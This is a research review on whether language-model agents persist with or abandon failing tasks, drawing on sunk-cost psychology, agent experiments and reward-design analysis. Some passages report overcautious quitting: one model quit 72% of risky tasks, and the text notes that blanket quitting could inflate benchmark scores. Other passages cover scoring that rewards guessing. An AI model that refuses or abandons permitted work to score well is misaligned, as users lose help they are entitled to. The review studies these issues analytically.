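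### How language models' estimates measure up

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software issues and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own run up to each step. The model had to give a range for the tokens or other resources still needed, or declare the task impossible within the budget.

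In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic. Later estimates weren't reliably better. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for telling feasible from impossible cases was 22 points higher over all steps than at the first step alone, but on the software issues Qwen3-235B's was 12.5 points lower.

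The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still labelled the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these failures may have been unpredictable until then, so the late predictions are weaker evidence of bias than the consistent underestimates.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible.

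| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms per estimate in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

*Results of stopping at the first "impossible", from Lin and colleagues.*

Stopping can save this much even though models recognize failure late, because a single alarm ends a run, even if the model would have called the task feasible again at the next step. A model that gives the right warning only a quarter of the time, independently at each step, will raise at least one alarm within five steps in 76% of failing runs. False alarms can also occur at any step of a successful run, so the share of successful runs stopped can be higher than the last column suggests. Overall, stopping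 lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose half of all runs succeed, failed and successful runs use the same number of tokens, and stopping saves half of the tokens in failed runs but lowers the success rate from 50% to 47%. Total token use then falls by at least 25%, and tokens per success by at least 20%. Lin and colleagues don't subtract the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every step from the savings they report, so the real savings would be smaller. They would also depend on the task. On the search questions, stopping saved almost nothing because most runs ended before the model predicted failure.

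## Do people and language models continue because of what they have spent?

An agent can estimate its chances well and still choose badly if it takes into account what it has already spent and can't recover. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect, or escalation of commitment when it leads someone to put more into a failing course of action. In 1981, two US senators defended an unfinished waterway by arguing that stopping would waste the money already invested. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) used the senators' remarks to introduce the experiments that made the effect well known.

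### The founding experiments

The psychologist Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would get \$10 million for research, while others took over from a predecessor who had already chosen. All of them learned how the funded division did over the next five years, then split another \$20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about \$13 million of the \$20 million, compared with about \$9 million in the other conditions. The first investment was \$10 million in every condition, so the experiment tested the effect of being responsible for a loss, not of having spent more.

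Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned customers buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the normal \$15 or get a discount of \$2 or \$7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

This is a good design, because a random discount is unrelated to the quality of the plays. But the evidence is weak. The study had only 54 customers, and the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The larger discount also had no more effect than the smaller one.

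In a better-known experiment, students imagined running an airline company and decided whether to fund an aircraft invisible to radar, just after a rival had launched a better one. When the company had spent \$10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using its last \$1 million to develop the aircraft, only 10 of 60 agreed.

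The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, a small further outlay completes a \$10 million aircraft, while in the second, \$1 million has to cover the whole project. Arkes and Blumer therefore tried a third story, in which the company would spend \$10 million from the start, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the remaining cost was now \$10 million, compared with \$1 million in the first story. If the finished aircraft would bring in \$3 million, a company should pay \$1 million to complete it but should not pay \$10 million to begin it. A student who ignored sunk costs could therefore have agreed in the first story and refused in the third, as most students did.

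Howard Garland (1990) used the same aircraft project and varied how much of the budget had been spent. People were more willing to continue when more had been spent, but the project was also nearer completion. When Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately, nearness to completion affected people's decisions and past spending did not. Being near completion is a good reason to continue if it means less work remains.

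### How well the results have held up

Attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed outcomes. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which people were responsible for a bad result and found no escalation. Białek and colleagues (2021) also found none in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, where 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues concluded that responsibility and past spending both tend to increase escalation, but most of this research uses imaginary scenarios.

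The sunk cost effect may also depend on what was spent. An influential 2001 study found a weaker effect for time than for money, according to Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a database of replications, records three failed attempts to reproduce an effect of effort alone. The human evidence is therefore weakest for time and effort, which are mostly what an agent spends.

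### Why people might do it

Arkes and Blumer's explanation is that people don't want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine they had bought two identical frozen dinners, one for \$3 and the other for \$5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the \$5 dinner and 2 chose the \$3 one.

The same motive can stop people from spending. In another story, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for \$10,000. About 77% of students would buy it if the company had just bought delivery trucks, but only 53% would if it had just bought a new press. Buying the competitor's press would have made the new one look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later experiments by Arkes, reproduced two of three results. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

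People may also continue out of self-justification, a different motive, because stopping would mean admitting that their own decision was wrong. This explanation predicts that those who made the decision will escalate more. When Arkes and Blumer described the aircraft company in the third person, the share who would finish the project fell from 85% to 64%, still far above the 5% who would start it. Schultze et al. (2012) found that people responsible for starting a project also judged new information about it more favourably, which partly explained why they reinvested.

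Another experiment raises doubts about both motives. Students imagined that they had paid \$100 for one ski trip and \$50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Just over half (33 of 61) chose the \$100 trip. But when students imagined winning a choice between the two trips in a radio contest, 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive one. They had paid nothing for either, so many of them may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

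Prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses, can explain why past spending matters without appealing to pride or guilt. It assumes that each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of $x$ hurts by $\sqrt{x}$. Driving through a snowstorm to a football game is like losing 4, so it hurts by 2, and the game gives 2 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket is therefore indifferent. Someone who paid 12 for the ticket feels $-\sqrt{12} \approx -3.5$ by staying at home and $2 - \sqrt{12 + 4} = -2$ by going, so that person goes. This explanation works only if people still count the ticket as a loss when they decide. Someone who has got used to the loss is indifferent, like the person with the free ticket.

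People may also continue because they have become too optimistic. Students told that the aircraft was nearly finished gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% for those told that work had not begun. However, Arkes and Hutzel found in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* that people still showed the effect when the story stated the exact chance of success. Optimism can add to the effect but isn't necessary for it.

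### When past spending is a good reason

McAfee and colleagues' reasons for attending to past costs were information, reputation and limited funds.

Time already spent can be evidence for continuing or for quitting. Suppose a bus runs exactly every 15 minutes. Someone who has waited 10 minutes will wait at most 5 more, so those 10 minutes are a reason to stay. But if the service may have been cancelled, a long wait is also evidence that no bus is coming. Arkes and Blumer accept that waiting for a bus isn't a pure case of the sunk-cost effect, because continued waiting can make success more likely.

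A company with limited funds can be right to finish a project that it was wrong to start. Suppose it has 100 to spend. Project A costs 100 and earns 130, while project B costs 80 and earns 140, so the company should choose B. If it has already spent 40 on A, the remaining 60 is enough to finish A but not to complete B. Finishing A is then the best choice, although a company with more money might do better to switch.

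People may also continue a project to protect their reputation. Suppose ending a project would save a company 5 but make its manager look incompetent, which the manager counts as a loss of 10. Continuing is then rational for the manager, even though it is bad for the company. A language model in an ordinary run has no career to protect, but a prompt can assign it the role of someone who does.

None of these reasons explains the theatre result well. Customers received the discount at random, nobody was watching how often they came, and a saving of \$2 over a season is too small to change how people spend their evenings. The experiment is therefore worth taking seriously even though it was small.

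### Language models in investment stories

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's model o4-mini, with 500 trials in each condition. On average, o4-mini gave a division that had done badly \$4.65 million of the \$20 million when it had chosen that division itself, and \$5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen it. Responsibility slightly reduced further investment, the opposite of Staw's result. The responsible executive was also told that continued employment depended on sound judgment, which may have encouraged caution.

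In a second experiment, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But it supported moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time, so its lack of support for reinvesting partly reflects a reluctance to endorse any plan after a bad result.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Pairs of equal rank escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), while pairs made up of a decision-maker and an adviser escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). All of these pairs were responsible for a failing investment. None had inherited the investment or had a division that did well, so we cannot tell whether past spending caused the escalation. Two equals might agree on the first proposal either makes, regardless of the investment's history.

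The reported figures are also inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give the average share allocated to the consumer division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which implies an overall average of about 0.73, but they report 0.487. The group averages are identical to the escalation rates, so they may have been copied into the wrong column. The 99.2% escalation rate needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

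Their last experiment put o4-mini in the role of a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The model gave that division 69% of a \$50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials. But the character's stock options were tied to the division. The character also feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. An executive in that position could have selfish reasons to support the division even if the company had spent nothing on it before.

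The experiment therefore doesn't isolate sunk cost. It had no comparison group, and the statistical test only compared the average with an even split. Isolating the effect of past spending would require a group with the same role, options and prospects but no earlier investment. Another group could keep the investment but hold options in the whole company, which would show how much the financial incentive mattered.

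In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120B stories about failing projects, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. The prompts either named the sunk-cost effect or presented a routine decision, used either textbook stories or invented ones, and varied the personality assigned to the model. In nine of the twelve combinations, the sentence about past investment made no difference. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in earlier studies of people.

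Naming the sunk-cost effect produced no similar change, but the model did respond to suggestion in another experiment. When Bose told it that it was in a famous experiment on conformity, it repeated a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time, up from 0%.

The stories made the right answer obvious by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. People can show the effect even when they know the chance of success, so the models do differ from people. But when a model abandons nearly every project in both versions, the test can't detect a small bias that would change a closer decision.

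Other tests of models in stories have given conflicting results. Bose cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects, while *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The *CogBias* benchmark combines sunk cost with three other biases in one score, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

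### Language models in the middle of a task

A model that gives the textbook answer about someone else's project may act differently when the project is its own search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with small collections of invented documents. In one task, the model had to find which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. The correct trail ran through the curator's delegation and biography, while a false one ran through the organising committee to a different person and organisation.

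Some agents started with no history, some with a record of ten searches along the false trail, and some with a record of ten searches for irrelevant documents. The two histories had the same structure and nearly the same length, and neither counted against the agent's 12 remaining tool calls. Xiao and Yu counted a run as switching if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the right route. Every model switched in every run that started with no history.

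| Model | Switched after irrelevant searches | Switched after the false trail |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% |

*Calculated from the differences that Xiao and Yu report, with 194 to 200 questions per model.*

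The false trail reduced switching in eight of the nine models, and the length of the text can't explain the reduction. The effect was modest in most of them, but Qwen3-Next was an outlier. Its switching had dropped sharply after only two steps on the false trail, which is a small investment.

Both histories contained the same amount of past work, but they differed in what the agent had found. The false trail gave it names to search for and a plausible answer, while the irrelevant searches gave it nothing to pursue. The agent may have believed the trail was promising, or it may have produced another search like the previous ten because language models tend to continue patterns in their text. An agent that accepted the false answer at once would also count as not switching, although it had stopped too early instead of persisting.

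Xiao and Yu tested for self-justification by describing identical work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in any of the ten models given this test. Qwen3-Next's estimated switching rate was 8 points lower when the work was described as another assistant's, the opposite of what self-justification would produce. These results are evidence against a human-like need to defend one's own decisions, but the agent had not actually done the work in either case.

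In an exploratory test, the agents did their own searching, and the search tool steered the first five results towards the false trail. Many runs ended before the agent made a sixth search. Qwen3-Next made one in only 25 of 200 runs, and switched in 24 of those (96%). The agent may have already doubted the trail in the runs that continued, so the 96% isn't comparable with the 23.5% in the table. Still, the early endings suggest that accepting a wrong answer was a bigger problem than staying on a false trail.

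*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people, using a task from earlier research that measures the point at which someone is equally willing to keep a goal or switch. GPT-5 had a stronger bias towards keeping its goal than people did. But some of that persistence may be correct if progress on the current goal reduces the remaining work.

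Their main experiment also shows that repetition isn't always an attempt to recover a loss. Players chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People gradually learned several, while most models either performed poorly or kept making one that they had already mastered.

### Why stories and real runs can disagree, and how to separate the causes

Part of the disagreement may come from the models, since Barkett and colleagues, Bose, and Xiao and Yu had none in common. The tasks also differ. A story usually states that the project is failing and offers an alternative, so the model only has to apply the textbook principle of ignoring sunk costs. In a real run, the agent has to notice the failure, estimate its chances and think of something else to try. If it fails at any of these, it may continue even if it gives no weight to what it has spent. The earlier work also fills much of the text that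 the model is continuing, whereas a story mentions it in a sentence.

A neutral history of equal length, like Xiao and Yu's, rules out context length as the explanation. To test for imitation, researchers could replace the record of earlier searches with a short summary of their findings. If the agent then switches as often as it does without a history, it was probably copying the pattern of its earlier actions. To test for optimism, they could state the chance of success, as Arkes and Hutzel did, or ask the agent to estimate it. They could also measure the true chance by having the agent continue many times from the same point, as Shen and colleagues did with coding runs.

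Those controls remove rival explanations one at a time. A more direct test would copy the theatre experiment. Every agent would get the same history, files and remaining budget, but the harness would state that the earlier work had cost either \$2 or \$200. It would also state that the price was set at random, so that the agent had no reason to treat a high price as a sign of a promising approach. The text would be almost identical in both versions, so neither its length nor the pattern of earlier actions could explain a difference in behaviour.

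The decision would have to be close for a sunk-cost effect to show. Suppose finishing costs 20 and success is worth 100, so the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 0.2. At a stated chance of 0.18, the agent should quit whatever the earlier work cost. If agents quit 70% of the time when the price of the earlier work was low and 50% when it was high, the 20-point gap is a sunk-cost effect. At a stated chance of 0.02, nearly every agent might quit at both prices, which would hide the same bias.

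## Do language-model agents stop when they judge that they are failing?

An agent that ignores sunk costs can still persist with a failing run. It may misread the evidence, for instance by mistaking a useless search result for progress. It may read the evidence correctly but overestimate its chances of success if it continues. Or it may judge both correctly and continue anyway, because its judgment doesn't affect whether it stops. Better monitoring helps an agent that misreads evidence, and better success estimates help one that is too optimistic, but neither helps an agent that doesn't act on its judgment.

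### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, separated these faults by deliberately breaking a search tool. Agents answered questions that each required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs in a collection of ten. They could take up to eight actions, including the final answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. The tool worked throughout some runs and never worked in others. In the rest, it either recovered after one to three failures or failed from the third result onwards. Always abandoning the tool at the first failure would therefore be wrong in some runs, as would never abandoning it.

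The researchers asked each model to judge each result in a copy of the conversation, so that the question couldn't affect the run. The models called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also recognised a paragraph with the needed facts at least 77% of the time when they first found it, so they weren't calling everything useless. The open models' written reasoning during the run usually contained the same judgments. Misreading the evidence therefore can't explain what the models did next.

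Five of the seven agents tested rarely answered a question after judging five results in a row useless. The counts were 1 of 292 questions for Qwen3-8B, 1 of 282 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 of 122 for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 of 284 for Qwen3-32B. In the other cases, these agents nearly always searched until they ran out of actions and left the question unanswered.

Overestimating the chance of success explains only part of this. When asked, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance of success if it answered immediately, and Llama underestimated its own chance if it did the same. These two models also rarely acted on their estimates. When the estimates favoured answering, Llama answered only about 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 11%. However, the models may not have formed these estimates before being asked for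 them.

A more charitable reading is possible, because the agents had no way to report failure and stopping meant answering from memory. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. At that rate, forcing an answer helps only if a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who considers wrong answers more harmful than that might prefer no answer. The experiment scored wrong and missing answers alike, but the basic instructions didn't include this or the limit of eight actions.

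### Comparing histories at the same step

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agents more information and measured whether they then stopped for the right reason. This is hard to measure because, if a tool is broken from the start, every result is useless, and an agent that always answers after five results looks the same as one that answers after five useless results.

The solution is to compare different histories at the same step:

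$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{every result useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

At the decision after the fifth result, for example, an agent that stops after five useless results in a row will answer in the first history and continue in the second, so the difference is 1. An agent that decides only by how long it has been running will make the same choice in both, so the difference is 0. The researchers averaged this difference over the decisions after three to six results.

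Without help, all four open models for which $\Delta$ was calculated had slightly negative values, between −0.11 and −0.02. An agent may sensibly answer once it has found something useful, which lowers $\Delta$. But in a separate analysis that allowed for this, each further useless result still didn't make the three smaller models more likely to stop.

| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Llama-3.1-8B: $\Delta$ | Qwen3-32B: success | Qwen3-32B: $\Delta$ |
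|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | −0.02 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Permission, budget and countdown | 31.2% | −0.10 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| The same, plus a price per search | 31.7% | −0.17 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Permission and the stopping rule in words | 26.7% | +0.09 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | 26.6% | −0.14 | not tested | not tested |
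| Harness enforces the rule | 32.8% | +0.37 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

*Success averaged over the six patterns of tool failure, from Zhang and colleagues.*

With Qwen3-32B, stating the budget worked as well as enforcing the rule, so we can't tell from success rates alone what an agent's stopping depends on. The difference appeared when the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions. With a broken tool, the three smaller models that had been told their budget then typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches and got no more answers right.

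### Telling the agent more

Waiting for the deadline isn't always a mistake, because when searches are free, an agent gains nothing under the Bellman equation by answering before its last action. The better test is the condition in which a right answer earned 1 point and each search deducted 0.05. After five failures, two more searches would deduct another 0.10, and in the main experiment a tool that had failed five times never recovered. Even then, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer.

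Other information changed the models' behaviour without making it depend on the evidence. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often gave up on tools that were about to recover. With tools that failed three times before working, it answered 55% of questions before seeing a real result. Llama and Qwen3-32B partly followed the written stopping rule, but the other two open models answered early regardless of their judgments. Showing the smaller models a running count of their own "useless" judgments didn't make them use the count to decide when to stop either, so the problem was not that they lost count.

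An agent can do well without stopping in response to evidence that it is failing. When given a price per search, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question where the tool broke, and its $\Delta$, estimated from when the tool broke instead of from its own judgments, was close to zero. It still got 66% of all answers right, compared with 61% under the enforced rule and 52% without help. Part of the gain came from a fix for badly formatted replies, which the earlier runs lacked. A developer who cares only about right answers within a fixed budget may only need to state a price.

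### Letting the harness decide

Under the enforced rule, the harness removed the search tool after the agent judged its search useless five times in a row, so the agent could only answer. The positive $\Delta$ in the table follows automatically. The increase in success is more informative, at 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a permanently broken tool, Haiku's share of correct answers rose from 0% to 38%.

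Five failures was the right limit only because these tools recovered early or not at all. When a tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%. As with Wald's test, how much evidence an agent needs before quitting depends on the prior odds that the tool will recover.

The rule doesn't need an extra question after every search. For three of the four open models, a simple program that searched the agent's written reasoning for judgments that a result was useless performed within about a point of asking that question. So did a program that checked whether the result shared words with the question, which shows that these failures were easy to spot. When the broken tool returned on-topic but unhelpful paragraphs, models still judged 84–97% of them useless, and after five such judgments they answered 2–23% of questions.

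Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, was a partial exception. The researchers had not saved most of its judgments, so they compared tools that broke at the start with tools that broke from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure, which is within the range of 8 to 19 points that the enforced rule produced in the open models. Its stopping therefore depended on the evidence. But Sonnet still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have applied, and enforcing the rule raised its success with a broken tool from 40% to 51%.

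It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond question answering. The models could often answer questions about Wikipedia from memory, but an agent with a broken compiler can't produce a working program that way. Real tools also fail in less obvious ways, by returning results that are partly right or out of date.

### Copying a failed call

An agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its earlier call rather than deciding to persist, since harnesses usually leave the failed call in the conversation next to its error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars.

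The average probability of a call, measured among four possible next calls, rose from 0.06 before it was tried to 0.54 after it failed. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they repeated the failed call word for word 19% of the time, though they had never produced it before the failure. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This left 83% of the effect, which must therefore come from the presence of the call's text. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made much difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

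Deleting failed steps from the conversation made one of these models repeat its failures more often when it worked freely on 24 tasks. The share of its failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%, because a model that always picks the most probable word will do the same thing again in the same situation. Yang's contamination model, in which clearing the conversation always helps, leaves out this case.

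Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut repeats from 31% to 8%, but the share of tasks the model solved stayed at 42%. The copying was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan tested none above 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models most people use as agents.

### Offering a way out

Developers can also give an agent an explicit way to exit. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, compared two ways to do this with four open models. In the first, they added an instruction to the agent's prompt telling it to exit when it had finished or could make no more progress. In the second, they used a separate prompt after every step to ask the same model whether the run should end.

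| Model and task | No exit | Exit instruction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, household tasks | 58.2% (25.9) | 31.3% (17.4) | 57.5% (20.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, household tasks | 76.1% (19.0) | 61.2% (13.8) | 70.2% (13.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grid world | 41.1% (27.1) | 41.1% (25.6) | 16.1% (6.6) |

*Success rates, with average steps per run in brackets, from Lu and colleagues.*

On household tasks, the separate check saved Mistral-24B a fifth of its steps with almost no loss of success, while the instruction nearly halved the same model's successes. With Llama-3.1-8B in the grid world, the check, rather than the instruction, hurt performance. A single "yes" ended the run, so a false alarm at any of the many checks could stop it. The rule that Zhang and colleagues enforced is safer in this respect because it needs five judgments in a row.

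Quitting can also help by letting a stronger model take over. When Mistral-24B handed its abandoned household tasks to Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate rose by more than 10 points within the same 40-step limit. Llama alone solved 76% of these tasks, so handing over makes sense mainly if the stronger model's steps are expensive.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks where a careless action could do harm. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Telling models that they could quit at any time raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit in certain situations, such as when they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by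 only 0.03.

Models responded very differently to the stronger instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23. GPT-5 quit 12%, but its safety score had started at 1.80. Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% and became no safer.

### Selective quitting or just more quitting?

Quitting is selective if an agent does it more often when it should than when it shouldn't. The safety scores can't show this, because every task in the test was risky by design. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that recognised a risky, ambiguous task and quit also scored 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. An agent that quit every task, citing its risk and ambiguity, could therefore have beaten every model in the study on both measures. This makes the small loss of helpfulness weak evidence that the models chose well when to quit.

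*AgentAbstain* (2026) provides a better test by pairing a task the agent should do with one it should decline. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. They wrongly declined at most 19.4% of the tasks they should have done, so their refusals were selective but far from complete. Even when a model could do the task that called for action, the median agent failed to decline the paired task 41% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at declining than at acting. Knowing when not to act is a broader skill than noticing that a run is failing, so an agent could do well on this test and still persist too long in the middle of a task.

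Agents in the middle of a task also differ greatly in how readily they quit. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report how two unnamed open models behaved on computer-security puzzles when they had a tool for giving up. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and Model E in fewer than 10%. On the harder set of puzzles, Model E hit its token limit in 81% of failed runs, and doubling the limit led to almost no more successes. Model E also made the same call at least three times in a row in 29% of runs, compared with 12% for Model F. In one run, Model E announced on two consecutive turns that it was giving up but the run continued, so an agent can evidently decide to stop and still fail to do so.

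Model F saved many tokens by quitting, but it didn't necessarily choose the right runs to quit. On the easier set, it solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others, so it may have abandoned some runs that it could have finished. We can't tell from the records how many, just as we can't for runs that a harness aborts.

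## How do training rewards teach agents to persist or to quit?

Model F often gave up and Model E rarely did, which may be partly due to how their developers trained them. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Any reward therefore implies a chance of success below which quitting has a higher expected reward than continuing, whether or not the developers chose that threshold.

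### The threshold that a reward implies

Suppose a run earns $S$ if it succeeds, $F$ if it fails and $Q$ if the agent quits. An agent with a chance of success $p$ earns $pS + (1-p)F$ on average by going on to the end, so quitting pays when

$$p < \frac{Q-F}{S-F}$$

If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and quitting earns $r$, an agent maximizes its expected reward by quitting when its chance of success is below $r$. If quitting also earns 0 and steps are free, quitting is never better than continuing. With +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, the threshold is 0.5, however much harm a failure actually does. If a faulty patch does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, an agent should submit only patches with a better than 0.9 chance of working. An agent that has learned the +1, −1, 0 reward will also submit a patch with a 0.7 chance, which on average does the user net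 harm equal to twice the benefit of a good patch.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about benchmarks. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model gets its best score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or doesn't. Developers who compare models by these scores will favour models that guess, even if the training reward discourages guessing.

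One paper proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 9 for a threshold of 0.9 and 3 for a threshold of 0.75. (The paper gives 2 for 0.75, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) A low threshold is sometimes right. If the user's own tests easily catch a bad patch, the agent may as well submit one that will probably fail.

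### Step costs and discounting

Developers can also subtract a small penalty for each step or discount rewards, for example by 1% per step of delay. The table shows the chance of success below which an agent should quit now rather than work 40 more steps.

| Reward for success / failure / quitting | No adjustment | Penalty of 0.002 per step | Discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
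| 1 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| +1 / −1 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Without a step penalty or discounting, the rewards in the last two rows imply the same threshold for continuing. A step penalty raises the threshold less when failure earns −1, because success and failure are then 2 points apart instead of 1. Discounting doesn't change the threshold in that case, because it shrinks the possible loss and the possible gain equally. When quitting earns 0.5 immediately, discounting makes continuing less attractive, and with 69 or more steps to go, the agent should quit even if it is certain to succeed. If quitting earns nothing, discounting alone can't make quitting the better choice.

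As with the broken search tool, an agent has no reason to quit early if steps carry no penalty, because it can still collect $r$ at its last step. Suppose each step reduces the reward by $k$ and has a chance $h$ of completing the task. One more step is worthwhile if $h(1-r) > k$. With $r = 0.2$ and $k = 0.002$, the agent should quit once $h$ falls below 0.0025, provided $h$ won't rise again.

Some developers limit answer length instead. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives no reward to answers over a token limit and lowers that limit during training. This shortens successful runs as well as failing ones, so the model learns to finish sooner but not to recognise when a run is hopeless.

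### Time limits that the agent can't see

Training runs usually have a time limit, and an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can learn distorted values. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move loses 1, staying put loses nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that sees the remaining time learns to stay put when it can't reach a goal in time, while one that doesn't see it sets off anyway.

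The second agent goes wrong because it estimates the value of each cell from the value of the next one, and the time limit cuts off this calculation only a third of the time. The paper's formula gives values of about 49, 31, 20 and 12 for cells one, two, three and four moves from the larger goal. But an agent four moves away can't arrive in time, so it can only lose 3 by trying. Methods that learn from the total reward of complete runs, which many language-model developers use, avoid this error, though an agent still can't adapt to a deadline it doesn't know about.

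Pardo and colleagues also note that an agent that knows its deadline may learn to take more risks as the deadline approaches. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw late errors of this kind in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, where a small language model had 12 turns to clear a Minesweeper board without hitting a mine. When only a cleared board earned a reward, the model hit mines more often in the later turns. When surviving with an unfinished board earned a reward of 0.5, the share of games that ended on a mine fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. Wins rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because careful play led to better positions.

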